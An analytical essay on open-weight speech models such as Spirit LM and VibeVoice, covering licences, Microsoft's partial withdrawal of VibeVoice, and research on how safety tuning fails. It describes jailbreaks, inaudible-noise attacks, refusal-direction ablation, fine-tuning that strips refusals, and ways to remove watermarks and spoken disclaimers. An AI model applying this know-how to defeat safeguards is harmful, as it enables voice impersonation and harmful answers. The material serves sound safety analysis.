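Nguyen and colleagues published Spirit LM without safety tuning and said so. In their paper's introduction, they write that applications for users "should integrate the necessary red-teaming work" and add safety instruction-tuning. They later acknowledge that the models need more work to be safe, and suggest watermarks and training on human feedback to reduce misuse.

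All of this is advice in a research paper. It doesn't define how much red-teaming is necessary, and people can download and use the model without reading the paper. To make the advice binding, Meta would have had to put it in the licence, which sets out what users may do with the weights.

### What Spirit LM's licence requires

Meta released Spirit LM under its FAIR Noncommercial Research License. According to VentureBeat's *Meta introduces Spirit LM open source model that combines text and speech* (2024), the non-commercial condition also applies to modified versions that people share. Meta's *Code World Model License* (2025) is a later edition of the same licence for a different model. It was last updated in August 2025, ten months after Spirit LM came out, so the wording of Spirit LM's licence may differ in places.

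The 2025 edition lets people run, copy, modify and share the model, but only for non-commercial research. This limit also covers the model's output. Anyone who shares a copy must use the same terms and include the licence text. An attached policy forbids many uses, including fraud, impersonating someone without consent and presenting the model's output as human work.

No clause in the licence requires red-teaming, safety tuning, a filter or a watermark. The closest requirement is to tell end users about known dangers. A university that put an untuned speech model online as a free research demo, with a warning that it may produce offensive language, would be ignoring Nguyen and colleagues' advice but probably complying with the licence. A company that did all the recommended safety work would still breach the licence if it charged for the service.

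Meta could try to add a safety requirement later. In the 2025 edition of its terms, it reserves the right to change them with immediate effect and treats continued use of the model as agreement. However, the new terms must be similar in spirit to the old ones, and someone who downloaded the files years ago may never hear about the change.

### Research-only, restricted and permissive licences

Developers can allow commercial use and still forbid particular uses. Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) let people use and redistribute a model freely as long as they follow a set of restrictions on behaviour. RAIL Initiative's *RAIL license generator frontend* helps developers write these licences. BigScience (2022), a research collaboration that trained the language model BLOOM, adapted BLOOM's licence into a general version for other models. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) also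 allows most commercial use but comes with a policy on forbidden uses, and the very largest companies need separate permission.

Permissive licences, which come from open-source software and creative work, have almost no conditions. Under the MIT licence, anyone may use, change, share and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 adds permission to use the developer's patents, and CC BY requires credit to the creator.

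| Type of licence | Commercial use | Uses the licence forbids | Safety work it requires from people who build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-only (FAIR Noncommercial, 2025 edition) | No | A long list, including impersonation without consent | None, apart from telling users about known dangers |
| Use restrictions (RAIL, Llama) | Usually yes | A list of harmful uses | Usually no testing or tuning |
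| Permissive (MIT, Apache 2.0, CC BY) | Yes | None based on harm; the general law still applies | None |

A developer's licence could require red-teaming, but this would be harder to enforce than a ban on particular uses. Outsiders can sometimes observe a forbidden use, while the evidence of testing is in the company's own files. The developer would also have to define how much testing is enough. The word "necessary" is precise enough for a research paper, but in a dispute a company would argue that it had done all the necessary testing.

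### Enforcing a licence step by step

If a company used Spirit LM to run a paid telephone service, which the licence forbids, Meta would have to learn of the service before it could act. A downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer, and Meta states in the 2025 edition that it processes no information about people's use of the model. It asks the public to report violations, but a caller who hears an artificial voice usually can't tell which model produced it. Spirit LM may be easier to recognise than most models because an unmodified copy speaks in one of four known voices, although other developers can train models on the same recordings.

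Meta then has to find out who runs the service. Some developers prepare for this by collecting names when people download the weights. The Hugging Face page for Llama 2, the text model behind Spirit LM, shows users Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* and requires them to share their contact information with Meta. This identifies only the people who download from that page. A third party has posted a full set of Spirit LM's files on another Hugging Face page, *Spirit LM Inference Gradio Demo*, with a notice about the licence and a link to it, but Hugging Face doesn't track how many people download those files.

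Meta would next have to show a breach, with evidence that the company is running Spirit LM and that the licence forbids what it does. Charging for calls is fairly easy to prove, but impersonation without consent is harder because Meta would also have to show that the person had not agreed.

Finally, Meta needs a remedy that stops the use. Under the 2025 edition it may terminate the licence, after which the user must delete the model and stop using it. Meta has no technical means of deleting the files, so it would have to rely on the user to comply or go to court in California, where the agreement gives the courts exclusive jurisdiction. A court order could be effective against a company with an office and a bank account there, but much less so against an anonymous person in another country. Even a complete win against one company wouldn't delete anyone else's copy.

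Copyright law also lets a developer ask a website to take the files down, which is cheaper than suing. Meta tried this in 2023 with LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2. It had given the weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week of the announcement. Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice, and GitHub removed a program that downloaded the leaked weights. People continued to share the weights elsewhere. So a developer can get a public link removed without winning a lawsuit, but can't recall the copies people already have.

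### Does copyright cover the weights?

A developer can enforce a licence as a contract against people who agreed to it. If copyright covers the weights, the developer can also act against people who never agreed, because copying the weights without permission would be infringement. Whether copyright applies matters most when someone gets the model from a third party and never sees the developer's terms.

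For ordinary software, the second route works. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 dispute over open-source software for model trains, a US appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can be liable for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract.

It is less clear that copyright applies to weights. US copyright protects works with a human author, and no person chooses the billions of numbers in a language model. A training program adjusts them automatically to reduce the model's prediction errors. On this view, the weights are like a large table of measurements, which may be expensive to produce but isn't a creative work.

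Developers can reply that people shaped the weights through creative choices, such as which data to include and how to design the model. They can also argue that the weights are part of a computer program, which copyright covers. But the creative choices affect the weights only indirectly, and two training runs with the same design can produce different numbers. I think this objection is serious, but it doesn't settle the question.

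Meta's licences also leave open whether copyright protects model weights, because a company can license only the rights it has and can't create a copyright by mentioning one. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which covered the first LLaMA, gives permission "under Meta's copyright interests". The 2025 FAIR edition refers more broadly to intellectual property and other rights that Meta owns.

If copyright doesn't cover the weights, Meta would have to rely mainly on the contract. Its 2025 edition treats any use of the model as acceptance, but a court might not hold someone to terms they had no reason to know about. Copyright more clearly covers the inference code, because people wrote it. That protection helps Meta only while users need the original code, and a skilled programmer can write a replacement.

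### The release and withdrawal of VibeVoice

Microsoft released VibeVoice under a permissive licence and then changed its mind. VibeVoice-TTS reads text aloud. It can produce up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers, and it imitates voices from short recordings. Microsoft built it on Qwen2.5, an open-weight text model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company released VibeVoice-TTS on August 25, 2025. A larger version with about seven billion weights followed a day later.

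Microsoft released VibeVoice's code and weights under an MIT licence, but it also published a model card, a page that describes a model and its limits. Jinstudio's *VibeVoice 1.5B*, a third-party copy of the smaller version, preserves the card's text. In it, Microsoft limited VibeVoice to research and wrote that the release was "not intended or licensed for" several uses, including cloning a person's voice without explicit, recorded consent, creating fake recordings of real events and changing a caller's voice during a live call.

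The MIT licence and the model card conflict. The licence lets people use the material without restriction, including in ways the card rules out. The card also forbids any use "prohibited by MIT License", which adds almost nothing, because that licence prohibits hardly anything. Microsoft could argue that the documents should be read together. A user could reply that only the MIT text is a licence and that the card just describes what the model is for. Microsoft could have avoided the argument by choosing a licence with use restrictions.

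The card listed three measures against misuse. Microsoft said it had added a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", to every audio file. It said it had also added an inaudible watermark so that others could check whether a recording came from VibeVoice. Finally, it said it logged requests in hashed form (codes that don't reveal the original text) to look for patterns of abuse, and published aggregated statistics every quarter.

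On September 4, ten days after the release, Microsoft deleted the larger model from Hugging Face and the code from GitHub. *VibeVoice* (2025), a backup on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software, records the deletion and what followed. The backup held the code from about two days before the deletion, and its maintainer had also copied the models.

Microsoft restored the GitHub page on September 5 without the code. In its notice, it said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but it didn't describe these uses, say how many there were or explain how it found them. They may have involved cloned voices, since the card mentions that risk.

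### What the withdrawal left online

Microsoft withdrew the larger set of VibeVoice weights and its code for running the model, but in August 2026 anyone could still download the smaller set directly from the company. Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page on Hugging Face offered the original weights in three files totalling about 5.4 gigabytes. The company's GitHub page linked to them, although it marked the corresponding demo "Disabled".

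vibevoice-community (2025), a group on GitHub, copied the code the day Microsoft deleted it, to keep it available. The group's version can clone voices from audio samples. It also lets users fine-tune the model on a new voice or language, which Microsoft had not yet released code for. The group links to copies of both models as well. It cites the MIT licence as its basis, and Microsoft's notice doesn't ask anyone to delete a copy.

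The larger model also spread from one uploader to the next. Vladiussion's *VibeVoice* on Hugging Face is a copy of a re-upload by another user, aoi-ot, whom Vladiussion thanks. It repeats the whole model card, including its description of the three safeguards. *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* adapts the model to a widely used software library, which makes it easier to run without Microsoft's original program.

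Companies also offered the models. In June 2026, AI/ML API's *Vibevoice 1.5b* documentation listed the smaller model as a hosted service that accepted scripts of up to 5,000 characters. The hosting company Replicate also listed VibeVoice in 2026, with instructions that load the larger model from another user's copy. Under the MIT licence, neither company needed new permission from Microsoft.

Microsoft continued the project but was more selective about what it released. In December 2025 it published VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller model for live speech that comes with a fixed set of voices. In January 2026 it added VibeVoice-ASR, which turns speech into text and so can't imitate anyone's voice.

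### Two versions of the notice

Microsoft later changed its explanation of the withdrawal. *VibeVoice* (ivanrdg, 2025) preserves the GitHub page from December 2025, when the wording was still the same as in the PyPI backup from September. By May 2026, Microsoft had replaced the final clause.

| Version | What Microsoft said it had done |
|---|---|
| September to December 2025 | "disabled this repo" until it could be confident that nobody could still use the tool for purposes it had ruled out |
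| By May 2026 | "removed the VibeVoice-TTS code from this repository" |

The earlier wording suggests that the withdrawal is temporary and sets a condition for ending it. Microsoft could hardly have met that condition, because people already had the weights and a licence to share them, and no change to its own page could make misuse impossible. The wording had also become inaccurate by December, when Microsoft was using the page described as disabled to publish VibeVoice-Realtime.

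The later wording is more accurate because it describes only what Microsoft removed, with no promise that the code will return. But Microsoft kept the original date on the revised notice, so someone who reads it now could easily assume that the company announced a permanent removal on September 5, 2025. Microsoft's reasons for the change aren't public. It may have given up on restoring the code, or just updated the text once the page held other models.

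### Which safeguards could work on a user's machine?

The model card doesn't explain where in the system Microsoft put its three safeguards, but there are only a few possible places.

| Safeguard on the model card | Where Microsoft could put it | What a user could do |
|---|---|---|
| Logging requests | A server, or code that reports to one | Run the model offline, or delete the reporting code |
| Spoken disclaimer | The inference code, or the weights if the model learned to say it | Delete the step, retrain the model, or cut the disclaimer from the finished recording |
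| Watermark | The inference code, or the weights of the part that produces the sound | Delete the step, or retrain or replace that part |

Logging, the clearest case, works on a hosted service but can't be part of the weights, which are only numbers and can't contact Microsoft. The smaller model's files use the safetensors format, which stores those numbers without any program to run. The redistributor behind *vibevoice-models* must therefore be wrong about logging in claiming that all three safeguards are "baked into the released weights".

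It is possible but unlikely that VibeVoice itself generates the disclaimer. A model could learn to end every recording with a fixed sentence if the recordings in its training data always ended that way. However, Microsoft's original instructions, preserved in the PyPI backup, describe VibeVoice as a pretrained model with no further training. Adding the disclaimer to each file in a separate step would be much simpler. The disclaimer would protect against a careless user who shares a recording without mentioning AI, but not against a scammer, who could remove it with any audio editor.

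A disclaimer or watermark in Microsoft's code can also get lost by accident when someone moves the model to another program. In *GGUF + pure-C++ runtime in CrispASR*, cstr announced a program that runs VibeVoice-1.5B with voice cloning but without Python, the language of Microsoft's original code. This program has the safeguards only if its author rebuilt them.

A commercial host can restore safeguards that a downloaded copy has lost. AI/ML API, for example, receives its customers' scripts, so it could log requests, add a disclaimer and close accounts. But a host has to choose to add these safeguards, and the MIT licence doesn't require it to.

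### Whom do licences and withdrawals stop?

Despite these weaknesses, a licence can affect many people's behaviour without a single court case, and a count of lawsuits would miss this effect. A large company has lawyers who read the terms, customers who ask about them and money to lose in a lawsuit, so it may decide not to build on a non-commercial model even if the developer would probably never find out.

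The evidence fits that argument but doesn't test it. Two companies hosted VibeVoice, as its licence permitted, after Microsoft had withdrawn the code. This suggests that a developer's evident disapproval isn't enough to stop a company that has legal permission. It doesn't show that the same companies would have obeyed a ban. Finding out would require comparing how often companies host similar models under non-commercial and permissive licences.

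A licence probably does much less to stop criminals. Someone who clones a voice to steal money already risks prison, and breaching Meta's terms adds little to that risk. A ban on impersonation may still deter a company from selling an irresponsible product.

Withdrawing a model can help by making it less convenient to obtain. Someone who finds the official demo of a voice-cloning tool closed may lose interest, and someone without technical skills may not know where to find a copy. Withdrawal also lets a developer stop contributing to a use it objects to. Microsoft's withdrawal was only partial. It stopped supplying the code and the larger model but kept the smaller one online, and in May 2026 it was still promoting VibeVoice-TTS on GitHub with sample recordings.

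The evidence that withdrawing VibeVoice reduced its use is weak. Hugging Face showed only 3 downloads in a month for Vladiussion's copy and 13 for Jinstudio's, but there are many other copies, and people who wanted the smaller model could still get it from Microsoft. Programmers can also install the code with one command from the backup on PyPI. Estimating the effect would require the total downloads across all copies before and after September 4, and some measure of how many people were using the tool to deceive.

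Withdrawal also puts well-intentioned users at risk, because they have to get the files from strangers. The page with Spirit LM's files includes advice for anyone worried about "pickles from unknown uploader" to use a copy maintained by a Hugging Face employee. A pickle is a type of file that can run hidden commands when a program opens it, so a malicious copy of a model could infect the user's computer. Microsoft could have reduced this risk by publishing checksums, short codes that let people verify that a copy matches the original, but that would have made the unofficial copies of its withdrawn model more trustworthy.

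## Does safety tuning survive once others can change the weights?

The effect of licences and withdrawals depends on what people choose to do with their copies. Refusals learned in safety instruction-tuning are part of the weights, so the model should still refuse for anyone who runs it unchanged.

Safety tuning may not be enough for a speech-and-text model, for two reasons. First, developers usually start from a finished text model that was safety-tuned on written conversations, and its refusals may not carry over to audio requests. Second, once the weights are public, anyone can train the refusals away, deliberately or by accident.

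### From written requests to spoken ones

Safety tuning in text teaches a model to refuse certain requests given as word tokens. Spirit LM instead receives spoken requests as speech tokens, which its base model, Llama 2, was not trained on. In many newer models, a component converts the sound into lists of numbers that take the place of word tokens. The written examples contain neither form, so refusals carry over only if the model treats the spoken and written versions as the same request.

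The training that adds speech can also weaken refusals. It consists mostly of ordinary material, such as recordings to transcribe and harmless questions to answer, which rarely gives the model a reason to refuse. In the test by Chen and colleagues, for example, LLaMA-Omni lost most of its refusals when the requests were spoken.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mostly better. The table shows the share of harmful requests that five open models refused when no jailbreak was used. The first two rows come from *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), and the others come from the English part of *VoxSafeBench*, by Wang and colleagues.

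| Model | Refused in writing | Refused in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Typhoon-audio | 43.7% | 20.4% |
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% |

The two sources used different requests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Typhoon-audio was already weak at refusing text requests, and it refused less than half as often when requests were spoken. The other four models' refusal rates fell little or not at all.

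The speech figures for Qwen2-Audio and Typhoon-audio are averages over six tones of voice. Both models refused least often when the voice was neutral (93.1% and 15.8%), and Qwen2-Audio refused most often when the speaker sounded angry. A developer who tests only one synthetic voice could therefore be misled, although the differences between tones were much smaller than the difference between the two models. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* found that refusals also depend on the subject, with higher rates for drug abuse, financial crime and privacy violations than for some other categories.

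Plainly harmful requests are the easiest case. Under single-turn jailbreaks in English, Kimi-Audio refused spoken requests less often than written ones (63.3% versus 78.0%), while MiMo-Audio refused spoken requests more often (45.6% versus 22.5%).

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a hosted model, protected secrets much less well in speech than in writing. Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat, format or save passwords, account numbers and similar details. Gemini disclosed them in 23.9% of written cases and 77.7% of cases in clear speech. The open models protected secrets poorly in both, disclosing them in 67% to 82% of written cases and 62% to 75% of spoken ones.

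A model that takes in speech directly can be as safe as a pipeline that transcribes the speech first. On the spoken jailbreaks in *AHELM*, GPT-4o Audio refused about the same share as a pipeline of OpenAI's speech recogniser and GPT-4o, which refused 98.9%.

### Which part of the model refuses?

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, investigated whether a model's refusal of a spoken request comes from the part that handles sound or from the text model behind it. They compared activity inside five models as each processed 588 pairs of harmful and harmless spoken requests. They then suppressed the pattern that distinguished harmful from harmless requests in one part of the model at a time, and measured how strongly the model still favoured starting its answer with a phrase like "I cannot" instead of "Sure".

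In Qwen2.5-Omni, suppressing the pattern midway through the text model lowered this score from 6.85 to slightly below zero, so the model no longer leaned towards refusing. Suppressing it where the sound enters the text model changed the score by only 0.013. A pattern computed from written requests alone had 99% of the effect on spoken ones. The model seems to refuse spoken requests largely by reusing what it learned in text. In the other four models, the effect was also much larger in the text model than where the sound enters.

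Part of the effect may come from wording, because only the harmless requests followed templates. When Foo and Lee used naturally worded harmless requests, the drop shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. They also used only speech synthesized from written text, and they don't claim that the text model alone determines whether to refuse.

This is convenient for developers, because a speech model can inherit its text model's refusals without separate safety training in speech. But changing the text model's weights can also affect how the speech model responds to speech. The refusal rates in Foo and Lee show how much depends on what developers do after choosing a text model.

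| Model | Text model it uses | Spoken harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5 | Llama 3.1, with its weights left unchanged | 87% |
| Ultravox | Llama 3.1 | 83% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama 3.1 | Almost none |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5 | 100% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5 | 68% |

DeSTA2.5 also gives its text model a transcript of the recording, which probably helps. The models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of further training, but a developer can't assume that a speech model built on a safe text model will be safe.

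### A defence that runs alongside the model

Someone can also make a speech model comply with harmful requests by adding inaudible noise to a recording. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) found that such attacks succeeded every time in some settings. Its defence, which is unrelated to Meta's Spirit LM, adjusts the model's internal activity while it processes a request. The paper reports up to 99% robustness with negligible loss of usefulness and no retraining.

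SPIRIT works while the model is running, so a developer would have to add it to the inference code, where it would be as easy to lose or delete as a filter.

SPIRIT could still be useful for a published model, because the person running the code is often not the attacker. A company that answers its phones with a downloaded model wants to stop callers from manipulating it, so it has good reason to keep the defence on. It may need the defence more than the operator of a closed model does, because publishing the weights lets everyone see inside the model, as the attackers studied by Djanibekov and colleagues could.

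### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model learns most of what it can do in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large collection of text or speech. Safety tuning comes later and uses far less data. It changes when the model uses an ability but mostly leaves the ability in place. For example, a model that has learned to write a convincing scam keeps that ability after it learns to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who describe fine-tuning as typically adding a "wrapper" over capabilities that are still there.

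Foo and Lee's experiment offers some evidence for this in speech models. They suppressed the refusal pattern without any further training, and 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals turned into harmful answers, compared with 49% for Voxtral, 10% for Ultravox and zero for DeSTA2.5. A single pattern therefore doesn't control refusal in every model, and the low figures don't show that Ultravox or DeSTA2.5 would withstand retraining.

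Removing a model's safety tuning takes very little data. According to the November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, fewer than 100 examples are enough to reverse a model's protections. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) cites earlier research in which as few as 10 were enough. It also cites researchers who undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2-Chat model for less than $200. The safety tuning that Nguyen and colleagues describe as good practice may therefore suit a hosted service, but it offers little protection if the builder publishes the tuned weights.

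### Losing refusals by accident

Refusals can also weaken when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on ordinary spoken questions and answers. They then gave each model 520 harmful requests in a synthetic voice and used a classifier to count harmful answers. The next table shows the results for training on randomly chosen portions of one question set.

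| Model | Harmful answers before | After training on 25% of the set | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 5.38% | 2.88% | 32.69% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 13.85% | 18.27% | 24.62% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.19% | 12.31% | 10.96% |

The rate rose in eight of the nine cases. Kimi-Audio's results are erratic, so a developer couldn't predict the damage from the amount of data alone. When Roh and colleagues instead selected harmless recordings that resembled harmful requests, Kimi-Audio's rate reached 87.12%. These recordings were indistinguishable on inspection from other harmless ones, so checking the training data for dangerous content would reveal nothing wrong.

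Research on text models is a poor guide to how further training affects the safety of speech models. Roh and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo 3 once on recorded questions and once on transcripts of the same questions, testing it on spoken requests both times. Training on recordings raised the rate of harmful answers from 7.69% to 20.19%, while training on transcripts lowered it to 2.12%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was higher after training on transcripts (16.35%) than on recordings (9.42%).

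Roh and colleagues argue that the retrained models still recognise harmful requests but have stopped refusing them. Their training left the part that encodes sound unchanged, so the text model received the same information as before, but that alone doesn't prove the text model still recognises harm. They also found that an internal signal linked to refusal had weakened, though for Qwen2.5-Omni they derived that signal by comparing 519 refusals with a single harmful answer.

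Their better evidence is that the retrained models refused again when instructed to. They added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each user's request, telling the model to refuse harmful requests. They tried this on three retrained models that had been among the worst affected, and harmful answers to the 520 requests fell to nearly zero in all three.

Choosing training data unlike harmful requests also helped Audio Flamingo 3, whose rate fell below its starting point. Qwen2.5-Omni still got worse in most tests with such data.

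Both remedies suit an honest user who knows about the problem, such as a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own recordings. It could choose the data carefully, add a system prompt and repeat the safety tests. If the hospital didn't know about the problem, it would see the model improve at its task, with no sign that the model had become less safe. Someone who wanted harmful answers would leave out the system prompt.

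### Training against simulated attacks

Researchers have tried to make safeguards in the weights harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which trains a model to stay safe after an attacker has fine-tuned it. They assume that the attacker has the weights but only enough computing power for perhaps 500 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once, based on a small batch of examples.

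TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusals or a method that suppresses knowledge of a subject. The developer then repeatedly makes a temporary copy of the model, attacks it with a short run of fine-tuning and measures how much of the safeguard is left. TAR uses the result to adjust the original weights so that the next attack will do less damage. Written as a formula, the developer looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

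λ₁ × E[ L_TR( attack(θ) ) ] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

In the first term, attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and L_TR is a loss, a number that is high when the safeguard has failed. E averages this loss over different attacks. The second term, L_retain, protects the model's general abilities. It rises when the model predicts harmless text badly or when its internal activity on that text moves away from the original model's. The two λs set how much each term counts.

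The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over many possible next words. This eventually held back the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

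TAR was tested on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, using multiple-choice questions on specialist knowledge related to weapons. Guessing gives a score of 25%, and a lower score means a better safeguard. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning.

| Subject | Original model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | General knowledge, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
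| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

An earlier method, RMU, reduced the biology score to 31.2%, but attacks raised it back to 64.9%. TAR did far better by this measure, but it also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer who wants people to use the model.

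The average also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can try several methods and keep the one that works. TAR was less reliable against types of fine-tuning that differed from its simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that developers could patch such gaps, but developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time (the paper's text gives 61.7%), compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. TAR's good results were therefore in suppressing knowledge, but most speech models rely on refusals.

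Later tests were less favourable. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other groups (Che and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues) found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it took a lot of computing power and was delicate. They say existing methods of this kind can consistently be reversed within several hundred steps.

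### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material at all. They trained several text models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data, and for the others they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

Analyzing hundreds of millions of documents closely would take a lot of computing power, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. A simple program searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 specialist documents. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. A small classifier then processed the rest, and the researchers removed those it classified as dangerous. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to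 train the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main training data.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and ran a separate test that didn't show the options.

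The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the kind of material they had filtered out. The filtered models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

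Filtering probably lasts longer because an attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model. But the attack used only 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of what the models saw in pretraining, and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. The result shows that filtering makes an attack considerably harder for an individual, but a well-funded group might still succeed.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models answered them well when each came with a research summary containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological weapons to the training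 data and found no convincing benefit.

Filtering works on a base model, which is an advantage for a developer like Meta. O'Brien and colleagues didn't teach their models to follow instructions or refuse requests. Meta published Spirit LM as a base model and could still have included this kind of protection.

### Would either method protect a speech model?

Tamirisa et al. and O'Brien et al. tested only text models, so their results don't show how well either method would work for speech. That probably depends on whether the developer wants to suppress knowledge or a skill.

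Filtering training data is more promising for dangerous knowledge, because a model that never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious can't explain it aloud. But most developers of speech models start from a text model that someone else pretrained, such as Llama 2 or Qwen2.5. If that model already has the knowledge, filtering the speech recordings won't remove it, and the text model's developer would have to filter the original data.

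The developer of the speech model would then have to avoid putting the knowledge back. Filtering by forbidden terms works only on text, and most of Spirit LM's speech recordings came without transcripts. The developer would need to transcribe them, and speech recognition errors could hide some of the specialist terms.

Adding speech would also test the safeguard for much longer than either paper did. At 25 tokens a second, Spirit LM's recordings contain up to 51 billion tokens before repeats are removed, more than a hundred times the amount in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. Most of this training would be harmless, and filtered models withstood harmless text training well. TAR gives more reason to worry because its simulated attacks lasted only 64 steps.

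Impersonation is a harder problem because a model learns it from many ordinary voices. Any recording of a person talking for more than a few seconds shows that a voice stays the same from one sentence to the next, and a model that learns this can continue in a voice it has just heard. No small set of recordings teaches voice cloning the way a set of virology papers teaches virology, so removing every recording that teaches it would leave the developer almost nothing to train on.

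Removing recordings of particular people, such as politicians, from the training data wouldn't help much either. Someone who clones a voice normally supplies a recording of it, so the model doesn't need to have been trained on that voice. O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness when they gave their filtered models the missing information. An attacker has to find that information first in the case of dangerous biology, whereas a short clip from social media may be enough to clone a voice.

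Removing duplicate recordings, which stopped Moshi from repeating a training clip, doesn't prevent voice cloning either.

TAR could in principle train a model to resist learning new voices. The simulated attacker would fine-tune the model on recordings of a person, and the loss would be high if the output sounded like that person. But the method that worked best for dangerous knowledge makes the model's predictions nearly random on the forbidden subject. In a model like Moshi, the tokens that carry a person's voice also carry the sound of the words, so making them random would ruin the speech. Tamirisa and colleagues' weak results for refusals are another reason for caution.

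Even if it worked, such resistance could stop a community from teaching a model its own accent, because that also involves fine-tuning on recordings of particular people. A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by limiting the voices the model can produce in the first place, as Nguyen and colleagues tried with Spirit LM.

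## Can a published model be kept to approved voices?

Developers have tried several ways to limit a speech model's voices. They can use speech tokens that carry little information about the speaker, as in Spirit LM, or tune the model on one voice, as in Moshi. They can publish ready-made voices but hold back the component that makes new ones. Or they can leave voice cloning in place but make it fail for people who have asked not to be imitated.

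### Tokens that leave out the speaker

In Spirit LM, the voice comes from the vocoder, not the language model. The vocoder's voice setting is a list of four numbers, with a one for the chosen voice and zeros for the others, so there is no setting for a fifth voice.

The extra tokens in Spirit LM Expressive could have reintroduced the speaker's identity. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues took features that capture how a recording sounds and trained them further to predict only speaking style. Predicting whether someone sounds sad doesn't require knowing who they are, so this should remove much of the speaker's identity. They describe no such step for the pitch tokens, although pitch helps make a voice recognisable. They tested how well the tokens preserve words, style and pitch, but not whether they preserve identity, so the test doesn't show how fully they achieved their "biometric-free"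 design goal.

Nguyen and colleagues still list impersonation among Spirit LM's risks, describing it as continuing a short recording in the same speaker's voice and manner. An unmodified copy can't do this, because it always answers in one of its four voices. The researchers don't explain the apparent contradiction or mention the four voices as a protection. They may have meant speech models in general, since they introduce the risk as one that comes with "being a speech model". They may also have been thinking of modified copies, because someone could train a different vocoder to speak the same tokens in another person's voice.

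The limit on voices comes from the tokens and the vocoder, so it should survive most ordinary modification. Fine-tuning the language model can teach it new things to say, but the phonetic tokens can encode little of a new voice. For example, when adamo1139 retrained Spirit LM to follow instructions, the model gained no new voices. Someone who wants a particular voice can get around the limit by replacing the vocoder.

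### One voice learned in training

Moshi's tokens can represent any voice. Défossez and colleagues kept the model to a single voice by using a consistent one for its side of the conversation during instruction-tuning. A voice artist named Alice provided the voice for the online demo.

The limit is in the weights and works much like a learned refusal. The model can still produce other voices, but training has made this unlikely. In an unmodified copy, the limit works well against accidental imitation, as the 98.7% consistency result showed.

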